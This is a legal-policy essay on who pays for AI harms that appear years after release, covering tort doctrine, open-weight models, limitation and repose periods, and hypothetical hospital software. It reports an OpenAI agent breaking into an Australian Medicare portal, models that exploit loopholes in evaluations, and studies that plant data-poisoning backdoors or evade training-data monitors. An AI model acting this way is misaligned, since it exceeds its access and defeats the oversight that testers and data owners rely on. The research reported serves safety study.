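# Assigning liability for AI harms that surface years after deployment

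## Liability law and the release of AI models

Liability law determines when one party must pay for harm to another. Most of the rules on accidents, dangerous products and careless conduct belong to tort law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation even without a contract with the defendant. In the United States, judges have made most tort law case by case, and each state has its own version.

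These rules apply to an AI model through the companies that handle it. The developer trains and releases the model, and the deployer uses it in a product, a service or its own work. One company often does both. Some of the harm a model causes may occur, or become apparent, only years after its release. Does anyone then have to pay for it, and if so, who and how much?

### What a claimant must show

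A tort claim has four elements: a duty of care that the defendant owed to the claimant, a breach of that duty, damage, and a causal link between the breach and the damage. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to read scans, and the model misses a patient's tumour. To win against the developer, the patient has to show that the developer owed care to patients like her, that it was careless (for example, by skipping a test that competent developers run), that with proper testing the model would have caught the tumour, and that the delay in treatment made her worse off.

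Her claim is for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Duty of care is rarely hard to establish where someone has suffered physical injury or property damage. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a company owes this duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that AI developers already come under it. Violating a safety statute is usually strong evidence that a developer breached the duty, and departing from the industry's own safety practices also counts heavily against it. Courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care.

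Causation is harder to prove, particularly when a third party misuses the model. Courts now tend to excuse the defendant if the misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that AI companies will struggle to argue this, because many of them have publicly acknowledged that serious misuse is possible. But courts can interpret "foreseeability" in different ways, and some have shielded gun manufacturers even from liability for misuse that the manufacturers could foresee. States may well differ in the same way over AI.

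Several companies often contribute to one injury. Under joint and several liability, a claimant who has lost $100,000 through the fault of two companies can collect the whole sum from either. The company that pays must then recover the other's share, and it bears that share itself if the other is bankrupt.

### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove a breach, so the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. The standard example is blasting. A contractor who uses dynamite to clear rock in a town may hire the best crew, measure every charge and warn the neighbours, and still crack the foundations of the house next door. The contractor has to pay for the damage because blasting carries some danger however well it is done, and the contractor chose to bring that danger into the neighbourhood.

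Courts impose strict liability for activities they consider abnormally dangerous, a judgment that depends on how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how much the activity is worth to society and how common it is in the community. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that developing the most capable AI models could conceivably qualify, since only a few firms do it and a model that can carry out cyberattacks on its own might pose unusually large risks. They do not expect courts to extend the category readily. Courts are slow to add new activities, and they usually decline to impose strict liability on a manufacturer for a dangerous object that has left its control. For example, a dynamite manufacturer is not normally strictly liable when a customer's blasting cracks a building's foundations. By the same reasoning, a developer might be strictly liable for what a dangerous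 model does on the developer's own computers, but not for what copies do after the developer has given them away.

Product liability is a separate set of rules for companies that make or sell defective goods, and it recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's blueprint. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. A design defect is a flaw in the blueprint itself, which makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. The third kind, failure to warn, occurs when the maker does not tell consumers about a risk that is not obvious.

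Only manufacturing defects carry fully strict liability. For a design defect, most American courts have the jury weigh the design's benefits against its risks, and a few require the claimant to identify a safer alternative. For warnings, the test is whether the maker behaved reasonably. Both tests are close to negligence. Digital copies of an AI model are identical, so a manufacturing defect would have to be something like a corrupted file. Claims about models will therefore nearly always concern design or warnings, and claimants would usually have to prove something close to negligence even under "strict" product liability.

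Product liability is particularly useful to people who suffer harm late because a maker's duties can continue after the sale. Sharkey cites the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential but non-binding summary of American law, under which a seller has a duty to warn once it knows, or reasonably should know, that a product poses a substantial risk. In her view, a developer cannot test a model before release, document the results and then disclaim responsibility for dangers that emerge in use. Scholars disagree about whether negligence, product liability or some stricter rule suits AI best.

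### Hosted models and open weights

How much a developer can do about a danger that emerges in use depends on how it released the model. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a model as a complex mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. The model's weights, often many billions of numbers learned in training, determine the particular function. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it by training it further.

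With a hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can log these requests and the model's answers. If it discovers a dangerous fault, it can add a filter, swap in a corrected version for all users at once, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. People then run the model on their own machines, retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass on altered copies, and the developer sees none of this. The developer can publish a warning or a corrected version, but it cannot recall the existing copies, and nothing obliges users to take notice. A carmaker that finds a fault can write to the car's registered owners, but there is no such register for downloaded weights. A download site may count downloads,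 but the developer cannot tell from the count who is still running the model or how they have changed it.

The difference in developers' control over hosted and open-weight models is less sharp in practice. The developer of a hosted model may delete its logs after a month or never look at them, and thieves may copy weights that the company meant to keep. The developer of an open-weight model has full control until it publishes the weights, so a claimant who alleges carelessness will mostly have to examine what the developer tested before then, what it found, and why it published.

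### Whether an AI model is a "product"

Product liability applies only to products, and American courts have usually not treated software as one. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described the case law as scant and noted an exception for software inside a physical product. Sharkey argued that courts should drop the distinctions between products and services and between tangible and intangible things. She considered the massive scale at which AI can cause harm reason enough to classify it as a product.

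The best-known decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which users talk with chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go forward, including negligence and product liability.

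The defendants had argued that the app was a service. The judge held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app's design, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia objected to things the chatbots had told her son, but she also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no mechanism for reporting problems and did not let users exclude indecent content, and that the company had programmed the characters with human mannerisms. Courts do not generally treat ideas or words as products, and earlier claimants had lost cases over video games and Dungeons & Dragons for that reason. But a Florida court had accepted that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product in a case where a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app distracted the driver. The defendants had also argued that the chatbots' output was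 speech under the First Amendment, and that this was a complete defence. The judge declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech.

The ruling concerned an app and leaves open whether weights alone are a product. The usual definition, in the Restatement (Third), is tangible personal property that someone distributes commercially, though it can also include things whose distribution and use are sufficiently similar. A free download of weights fits this definition badly. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the limits on the scope of product liability.

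Garcia's claims against Google bear more closely on open release. She alleged that the model behind Character.AI began at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing infrastructure. The judge allowed her to argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component part, because she alleged that Google had contributed its own technology and had taken a substantial part in building it into the app. It would not have been enough to allege only that the app used technology similar to Google's, which Google had made public. A developer that publishes its weights and has no dealings with the people who download them could cite this reasoning in its defence. The reasoning does not fit that case perfectly, though, because published weights are a working component and not merely similar technology.

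Sharkey reads the law less favourably to developers. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, in which the Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of a bare-metal turbine could owe a duty to warn about asbestos parts that another company added later. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might likewise have to warn or build in safeguards once it learns that users are retraining its model to produce sexual images of children. However, *DeVries* arose under maritime law, so state courts need not follow it.

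Duty is similarly uncertain. In Florida, a person who creates a foreseeable risk to others must take care to reduce it, but only if they are in a position to control it. The judge in *Garcia* found that, on the facts alleged, a company that had released its app to the public and was still running it met this condition. The case did not raise the question of whether a developer would also meet it if its control ended on the day of release.

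*Garcia* is a modest precedent. The judge was ruling on motions to dismiss, for which the court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. In July 2025 the court refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal, according to National Law Review. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this suit and several others, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed the case because of the agreement and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Most viable tort claims settle before judgment, which is one reason the law on a new technology develops slowly.

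The argument has since moved to other courts. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, by National Law Review's count, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). The title does not establish that ChatGPT is a product. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) explains that coordination is not a ruling on the merits, and that courts had not yet adopted a general theory of duty or defect for these systems. An April 2026 ruling in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which Courthouse News covered, addressed the overlap between a federal suit and a state one, not whether ChatGPT is a product.

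AI companies continue to deny that product liability applies to their chatbots. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google argued in a May 2026 motion that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability. In three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI went further and told a federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product at all, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A claimant who relies on product liability today can cite a federal trial judge's favorable ruling on defects in an app, but would still have to litigate almost every other issue.

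### When the harm comes late

Garcia had advantages that a later claimant might lack. She sued in the same year that her son died, while the app was still running, and she could quote his conversations with the chatbots in her complaint. She could also sue Google, one of the richest companies in the world, alongside the smaller Character Technologies. Even so, she alleged that the founders' return to Google had left Character Technologies a shell.

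Ordinary liability law assumes that a claimant can identify the injury, its cause and a defendant reasonably soon after the act, which may not be possible with an AI model. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a person's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. If she finds out ten years later, the deadline for suing may have passed, the logs may be gone and the developer may have closed. If the model was open-weight, the developer may never have had any record of the criminal's copy. American lawmakers faced a similar problem with buried chemical waste, and in 1980 they passed the Superfund law, which makes past and present parties pay for the clean-up.

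## How an AI harm can stay hidden for years

Years can pass between an AI model's release and the day someone connects it with a harm. The injury may develop slowly, happen in a moment but go unnoticed, or be well known without anyone knowing its cause. These differences matter in law because some deadlines run from the defendant's act, some from the injury, and some from the victim's discovery of it.

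### Five kinds of delay

Some injuries develop slowly, such as the illnesses that asbestos fibres can cause decades after people breathe them in. An AI model could do gradual damage if a hospital used it to set drug doses and it set them slightly too high. No single dose would look like an accident, and patients might take the drug for years before a blood test showed that their kidneys were failing.

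A flaw can also lie dormant until something triggers it. Suppose a model writes a program that works out when patients are due for their next injection, and the program mishandles leap years. A hospital that installs it in March 2028 will see nothing wrong until 29 February 2032. Similarly, a security hole does no harm until an attacker finds it. In both cases the flaw is there from the first day, but until something triggers it, nobody has suffered an injury to sue over.

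Sometimes the harm happens at once and nobody notices. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models and was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

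OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the message the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The government then made the breach public. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had criticised OpenAI's response.

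OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records or personal information, so the breach may not have injured anyone in the legal sense. The delay was also short because OpenAI had run the agent itself and kept records that it could search two months later, which will often not be the case. If a stranger had run a similar agent on downloaded weights, OpenAI would have had no records to review and Services Australia would have received no email.

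In other cases, later tools or further training create a danger that did not exist at release. A model published in 2027 might be unable to break into a company's network. By 2030 someone may have written a program that lets the same model run commands, keep notes and try again after each failure, and with that help it might succeed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) observes that gains in AI capabilities come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as refining it for a specific task or letting it use more computing power on each answer. Anyone who holds a model's weights can try these techniques, including ones invented after the developer tested it.

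Finally, people may know about an injury for years before anyone traces its cause. Doctors were treating young women for a rare cancer before researchers linked it to DES, a drug the women's mothers had taken during pregnancy. Similarly, the victim of the stolen bank login in van der Merwe and colleagues' example could notice the missing money at once and still not know how it was stolen. A hospital that gives a patient the wrong dose may blame a nurse until someone finds the same error at other hospitals that use the same software.

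These delays can add up. A flaw may lie dormant for five years before something triggers it, and the people it injures may then wait another five years for an explanation.

### What checks at release can miss

Careful testing before release would shorten some of these delays, since a developer that finds a flaw can fix it or withhold the model. But testing has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

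Flaws can also enter through the training data in ways that are hard to see. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open-weight models on "poisoned" examples, chosen to give a model a hidden habit. In a harmless version of the experiment, the habit was answering in German. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never did so. A model trained on the same examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained a particular name, and never otherwise. Training for just as long on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect.

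The effect was smaller for misaligned answers, meaning ones that are harmful or contrary to what a developer intends. When prompts carried one particular instruction, the untrained model gave such answers 4.3% of the time. The rate peaked at 6.7% after training on poisoned examples alone, and at 15.7% when those examples made up a fifth of a mixture with clean data. With an ordinary instruction, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time, so a tester who used ordinary prompts would have noticed nothing unusual. An auditor who trained a model on the poisoned examples alone would also have missed most of the effect.

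Clarke and colleagues built the poisoned data themselves, and they did not test the initial training of a model or the full fine-tuning of larger models. They also combined the poisoned and clean examples in one round of training. Their results therefore do not show that a customer who later fine-tunes a released model on clean data would bring out a flaw the developer had missed.

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model that behaved well until a single small update on harmless data made it misaligned. They also proved that two models can give identical answers to every possible question and still differ in whether such an update would make them misaligned. A tester who only puts questions to a model and reads its answers (a "black-box" test) therefore cannot rule out this weakness, however many questions they ask. The researchers do not claim that the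 weakness commonly arises in ordinary training.

Developers also screen training data before they use it. At Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested this screening by telling a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor, which an outside attacker normally could not do. The monitor is only one of several defences, and Anthropic never deployed the resulting models. The experiment is good evidence that screened data can still do harm, but only weak evidence of how often this happens.

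Screening can fail even without an attacker. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on a version of Gemini with some unwanted traits, including confusion about dates and a readiness to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Engels and Nanda report that removing the training examples that display such a trait often works surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, both traits disappeared when a different model wrote the example answers but remained when the researchers deleted the prompts. The researchers still do not know exactly which examples, or which features of them, pass on the behaviour. If a developer's own specialists cannot find the source of a fault while they have the model's training data, an expert witness is unlikely to do better ten years later.

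None of these studies measured how many released models carry hidden flaws, and most of the researchers created the flaw they were looking for. But ordinary flaws can also go unnoticed for a long time. A model that sometimes writes insecure code can pass its release tests because the testers never asked for the kind of program where the flaw appears.

### Whether models last long enough

AI companies replace their models quickly, so one might expect a model from 2027 to be gone long before 2033. Long delays would then be rare, because a flaw could not be triggered in a model that nobody was running. The best figures for this objection come from Hugging Face, which runs a large site for sharing open models. Its *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

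Individual models vary greatly from that average. About half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular ones account for 49.6% of all downloads. Some of the popular ones are old. According to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, "old models" make up more than 74% of the downloads of Google's models, and one of them, BERT, released in 2018, makes up 64%. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, examined the 3,000 most downloaded models as of July 2026. The most downloaded was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model from 2021 for comparing the meaning of texts. It had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the total.

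Download counts are a poor measure of use because they can overstate or understate it. Friedman notes that they measure the retrieval of files. AI World, which publishes data on the AI industry, points out that some people download a model repeatedly to raise its count, and Hugging Face adds that automated systems inflate the figures for small models. But a firm that downloads a model once and builds it into a product may run it for ten years without adding to the count again, so its engagement could appear in Hugging Face's data to have ended on the first day.

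BERT and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 also have narrower uses than the models that now write code and hold conversations. They are evidence that an open model can stay popular for years if it does its job well enough and costs little to run. Users may replace large models sooner, because they have more to gain from switching to a better one.

A model can also remain in use under another name. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and more than 200,000 when it includes every model tagged with the name. A model fine-tuned from Qwen starts with Qwen's weights and may inherit its faults along with its abilities. Further training might remove a fault, but someone who does not know about the fault has no reason to check whether it did.

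The objection is weakest when the harm comes from something the model made, because code keeps running after its author has gone. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tracked 648,959 lines of code that AI agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. They recorded whether anyone had changed or deleted each line by the end of 2025. Every line had at least five months of follow-up, and the typical unchanged line had about seven. They weighted each contribution equally so that a few huge ones wouldn't dominate the results.

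| Who wrote the code | Share of lines changed or deleted |
|---|---|
| AI assistants working under a developer's supervision | 24.1% |
| People | 34.5% |
| Devin, an AI agent sold as an autonomous software engineer | 38.0% |

Three-quarters of the lines of code from supervised assistants were still unchanged when the study ended. The lines that did change typically changed within about 40 days, which suggests that projects tend to revise new code early or leave it alone. Only about 36% of the changes to AI-written code were bug fixes, and a maintainer who edits a line to add a feature may leave a flaw in it.

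How long AI code lasts compared with human code is less certain. When the three researchers counted every line equally, the difference between AI and human code was no longer statistically significant. Other researchers have reached conflicting results, some finding that human code lasts longer. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) therefore repeated the comparison in 88 ways. In nearly all the analyses that found a clear difference, code from supervised assistants lasted longer than human code. For Devin, the result depended on the method, and no analysis that compared its code with human code in the same project found a difference.

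For liability, the fact that most of the AI-written code stayed in place matters more than how it compared with human code. But this evidence covers only seven months, and open-source projects may treat their code differently from a company that sells software to hospitals. AI agents have not been writing large amounts of code for long enough for anyone to have followed it over many years.

The objection probably holds for most models. Few people will be running a typical 2027 model in 2033, and a company that hosts its own models can withdraw one from all users at once. Long delays will come mainly from a small number of popular open models, models derived from them, and code that stays in use after the model that wrote it is retired.

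### A test case

One invented case with fixed dates makes it possible to compare how different legal rules would treat such a delay.

| Date | Event | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | A developer publishes a model's weights | – |
| 2029 | A firm that has fine-tuned the model sells hospital software containing code that the model wrote | 2 to 3 years |
| March 2033 | Attackers exploit a recurring flaw in that code and injure patients | 6 years 2 months |
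| June 2036 | A security researcher identifies the cause | 9 years 5 months |

The flaw is mundane. When the model writes code that handles network requests, it sometimes leaves out the check that the sender has permission. The firm uses its fine-tuned copy of the model to write much of the hospital software, and its reviewers overlook the missing check. The software works normally for several years. In March 2033, attackers send it unauthorized requests that alter patients' medication doses. Several patients suffer serious injuries before the staff notice.

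The patients know immediately that they have been hurt, and the hospital soon learns that someone broke in. But the attackers have erased their traces, and the first investigators wrongly conclude that they used a stolen password. Three years and three months later, a security researcher finds the same check missing from unrelated programs that other companies wrote with the 2027 model. She then finds it missing from the hospital software too and works out how the attackers got in. Her discovery connects the injuries to the model, but it does not show whether the firm's fine-tuning made the mistake more common.

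In this case, a flaw lies dormant and people are late to trace the cause of the harm. Nobody needs to be running the 2027 model in 2033, because the harmful code has been part of the hospital software since 2029. That code would have to stay in service for about four years, which is plausible but longer than any of the studies of AI-written code lasted.

No patient had an injury to sue over until March 2033, six years after the developer published the weights. From then until June 2036, injured patients could have sued the hospital, and perhaps the firm that sold the software, but they had no reason to suspect the developer.

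## Time limits on claims

The patients in the test case may be too late to sue the developer by June 2036, when they learn why they were hurt. The limitation period starts when a claim accrues, which is the day the claimant could first sue. For an accident, that is normally the day of the injury. A court will dismiss a claim filed after the period ends, however strong the evidence. If a car hits someone on 1 March 2033 in a state with a three-year limit, she has until 1 March 2036 to sue the driver.

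That rule suits car crashes, because the victim knows at once that she is hurt and usually knows who did it. For less obvious injuries, many states apply a discovery rule, which starts the period only when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the injury and, in some places, its cause. States also commonly suspend the period while the claimant is a child. A statute of repose favours the defendant by setting a final cut-off counted from something the defendant did, such as selling a product, so it can run out while the product is still working normally.

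Suppose the attackers in the test case had struck in March 2038 instead of March 2033, in a state that allows three years from the injury to sue but bars any suit filed more than ten years after the defendant's act.

| Date | Event | Effect on the claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The developer publishes the weights | The ten-year repose period starts |
| 2029 | A firm sells the hospital software | None |
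| January 2037 | Nothing visible happens | The repose period ends, and the claim with it |
| March 2038 | Attackers injure patients | The three-year limitation period would have started |
| March 2041 | – | The limitation period would have ended |

These patients lose their claim 14 months before they are hurt. A discovery rule would not help them, because it delays only the limitation period. The law firm Downey Brand's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds State Law Claims Cut Offs for Contamination Damages* gives a real example from California, where a ten-year repose period bars certain claims over hidden construction defects, even if the defect first injures someone after the period ends.

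### Slow diseases and the discovery rule

Tom Urie worked for about thirty years as a fireman on steam locomotives, which dropped sand on the rails for grip. Badly adjusted equipment filled the cabs with silica dust from the sand. In May 1940 he became too ill to work, and within weeks he was diagnosed with silicosis, a lung disease. He sued in November 1941 under a federal law that gave railway workers three years to file after a claim accrued.

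In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Urie v. Thompson* (1949), a railroad worker sued over a disease caused by breathing dust on the job. The railroad argued that Urie must have contracted the disease long before November 1938, the cutoff for his claim, so his time had run out before he knew he was ill. Another reading would have treated each breath of dust as a separate wrong and limited him to the damage from his last eighteen months of work. The Court rejected both because it did not believe that Congress had meant to punish "blameless ignorance", and it treated Urie as injured only when the accumulated effects of the dust appeared. A patient whose kidneys fail after years of slightly excessive doses from an AI system would be in much the same position.

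But *Urie* interpreted a federal statute, and states could still count time limits from exposure, as New York did until 1986. In 1954, Mindy Hymowitz's mother took DES, a pregnancy drug that researchers later linked to cancer in daughters. The state suspended the daughter's three-year limit until she came of age, so it expired in December 1975, when she turned 21. Her cancer appeared in 1979, according to the trial judge, Ira Gammerman.

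New York's highest court had recognized that the exposure rule was ending DES claims before victims discovered their injuries, but it left any change to the legislature, which acted in July 1986. Under the rule in the New York State Senate's *Certain actions to be commenced within three years of discovery*, a person has three years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, an injury from the latent effects of exposure to a substance. This period runs even if the cause of the injury is unknown. Someone who learns the cause within five years of discovering the injury has one year from learning it to sue. If her original three years have already ended, she must also prove that the scientific or technical knowledge needed to identify the cause did not exist before they ended.

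John Giordano tried to use this extension when he sued in July 2003 over a series of strokes he had in March 1999 after taking a dietary supplement containing ephedra. News reports had alerted him to a possible link five months before he sued. In *Giordano v Market Am., Inc*, Smith (2010) wrote for New York's highest court that the extension depends on when the relevant experts generally accepted the link, not when the public heard of it. The court also held that even effects hidden for a few hours can be "latent", but that the extension covers only exposure to a substance.

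This restriction would exclude most AI harms, such as a stolen bank login. The patients in the test case have a slightly better argument, because the attackers altered their medication, and a drug is a substance. A court might well reply that the hidden danger lay in the software and that the legislature was thinking of toxic materials.

### Reviving expired claims

A new discovery rule does little for people whose claims have already expired, so New York also reopened expired claims for one year, but only for injuries from five substances: DES, asbestos, tungsten carbide, chlordane and polyvinyl chloride. Gammerman explains that the Assembly had voted to revive claims over all toxic substances, but the Senate wanted a narrower law. The two chambers settled on substances with an identifiable group of victims so that the state could predict the cost.

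Hymowitz sued under this provision. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly and Co*, Wachtler (1989) upheld it for New York's highest court, mindful of nearly 500 similar DES suits. Other courts read the statute's list of substances strictly. The Second Circuit (1989), a federal appeals court, refused to revive a claim over DEN because the statute did not name it, although the claimants described DEN as nearly identical to DES.

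A legislature could revive claims over a particular AI model in the same way, but if the law named only the original model, a developer might argue that a fine-tuned version under another name was not covered. Costs would also be harder to predict than for DES, since nobody has a list of the programs that an open-weight model helped to write.

### Section 309 and the gap it left

In 1986, Congress added a discovery rule to the Superfund law for state-law suits over hazardous substances. The rule is in section 309, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Actions under State law for damages from exposure to hazardous substances*. Each state keeps its own limitation period, but the period cannot start before the claimant knew, or reasonably should have known, that the substance caused or contributed to the harm. For a child, it can start even later, when the child comes of age or gets a legal representative.

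Section 309 is more generous to claimants than New York's basic rule because it starts the time limit when the claimant knows the cause of the injury. It covers only substances released into the environment from a facility, so it would not cover injuries from faulty code. A legislature could copy its wording for AI, but one Supreme Court case shows what that wording would leave out.

CTS Corporation stored hazardous substances on land it owned in North Carolina. It sold the land in 1987 with a promise that the site was environmentally sound, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014). In 2009, people who had since bought parts of the land learned that the substances had contaminated their well water. North Carolina did not allow suits more than ten years after the defendant's last culpable act, which the trial court dated to 1987. The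 deadline to sue had therefore passed in 1997, twelve years before these owners learned of the contamination.

The neighbours relied on section 309. In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to two, holding that the section overrides state limitation periods but not statutes of repose, according to SCOTUSblog's *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger*. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Breyer, dissented. She thought the two kinds of time limit were not so different, and that Congress could achieve its purpose only if federal law overrode both. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Remedying Toxic Exposures* notes that the ruling did not affect the federal clean-up requirements, so CTS could still have to clean up the site even though its neighbours could not sue it under state law. A federal discovery rule for AI harms would need to mention repose expressly, or state statutes of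 repose could still bar claims.

### Whether repose is justified

One reason for repose is that evidence disappears. To defend itself in 2036, the developer in the test case would have to explain decisions its staff made in 2026, though the engineers may have left and the test results may be gone. With repose, a company and its insurer also know when a risk is over. An insurer will find it hard to price a policy on a product that could still produce claims in fifty years, and investors may avoid a company with liabilities that nobody can estimate.

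Small aircraft are a good example because they can fly for decades. *Remembering GARA* (2024), from the aviation trade publication AIN, reports that the industry delivered nearly 18,000 aircraft in 1979, about 2,500 in 1985 and 1,300 in 1993. The U.S. Congress responded with the *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* (GARA), which bars most suits against the manufacturer of a small aircraft if the accident happens more than 18 years after the first delivery. When he signed it, President Clinton spoke of bringing jobs and growth back to the industry (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1994).

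The delivery figures are weaker evidence for statutes of repose than they look. Most of the fall in deliveries came by 1985, during a period that included a deep recession, and it is impossible to tell from the figures alone how much of it lawsuits caused.

The main argument against repose is that it leaves the loss with people who could not have sued any sooner. Lost evidence also hurts claimants at least as much as defendants, because claimants have to prove their case, and old evidence is not always lost. Gammerman gave little weight to the concern about lost evidence in *Hymowitz* because the drug companies had for years been defending similar DES suits that were filed in time. An AI developer could keep its test records and a copy of the weights fairly cheaply, but it would have less reason to once the repose period had ended.

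Congress addressed some of these objections by adding exceptions. GARA does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly concealed required safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration, if the information bears on the accident. It also does not bar claims for people who were not aboard, such as someone on the ground. A repose statute for AI could make a similar exception for people who never chose to use the model, which would cover the patients in the test case. The concealment exception would be harder to copy, because it depends on there being a regulator to which the company must report safety information.

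### When a model's clock starts

A repose period has to start from some event. For an AI model, that could be the first publication, each new version, each download, or the last day the developer offers the model. Courts have faced a similar question under GARA, where each aircraft has its own 18-year period from its first delivery and a new part gets its own 18 years from its installation. They have therefore had to decide what makes a part new.

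In 1997 a helicopter on a sightseeing tour ran out of usable fuel and crashed, 23 years after its first sale. The one survivor, the dead pilot's estate and the pilot's employer sued because the flight manual contained no warning that the last two gallons in the tanks were unusable. In *Caldwell v. Enstrom Helicopter Corp*, Graber (2000) held for a federal appeals court that the manual was part of the helicopter. The suit could go ahead if the manufacturer had changed or deleted a fuel warning within the last 18 years, and that change allegedly caused the crash, but a change of typeface would not be enough.

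A manufacturer does not restart the time limit on claims by leaving its instructions unchanged. TCJL's *SCOTX Grants Mandamus Relief* describes a fatal 2017 accident involving a helicopter that Bell had sold in 1997. The Texas Supreme Court ruled for Bell in April 2026 because the instruction that the claimants blamed had not changed since 1997, as Justia's *Aviation Opinion Summaries* explains. In a 2024 case against Cessna, Oklahoma's highest court similarly thought that a suit over a manual's failure to correct a design flaw would let claimants get around the time limit, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in GARA Case* (2024).

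Courts disagree more about identical replacements. Robinson Helicopter Company delivered a helicopter in December 2000. Its main rotor hub and blades were replaced with identical parts in December 2018, six days after the 18-year period ended. The helicopter broke up in flight over Hawaii the following April, killing all three people aboard. In *McAuliffe v. Robinson Helicopter Co* (2026), Judges McKeown and Friedland disagreed about whether the new parts restarted the period. McKeown, writing for the majority, held that they did because the statute requires replacement, not alteration. Friedland read *Caldwell* as requiring a material change and would have ended the suit. The parents of one victim must still prove that the hub or blades caused the crash. Robinson obtained an extension until 13 October 2026 to seek U.S. Supreme Court review, according to the docket in *Robinson Helicopter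 Company, Inc., Applicant v. Mirna McAuliffe* (2026).

For AI, this disagreement would matter whenever a developer releases a new version that still has an old flaw. Under the majority's reasoning, the new version would start a new period for that flaw. Under Friedland's reasoning, the claimant would have to show that a change in the new version caused the harm. It is possible to show this with a flight manual, because anyone can compare the old and new fuel warnings. But retraining a model can alter billions of numbers at once, and even the developer may be unable to tell which change caused a particular mistake.

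Robinson Helicopter Company (2026) cites the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, for the view that replacing one sub-part does not restart the period for the whole part. By analogy, a developer that replaced only a safety filter could argue that the period for the underlying model had not restarted. This may be sensible, because if every update restarted the period, a developer might decide it was safer to leave a known fault alone. After *Caldwell*, AVweb's *GARA* warned that manufacturers might have unwittingly increased their liability by revising their manuals.

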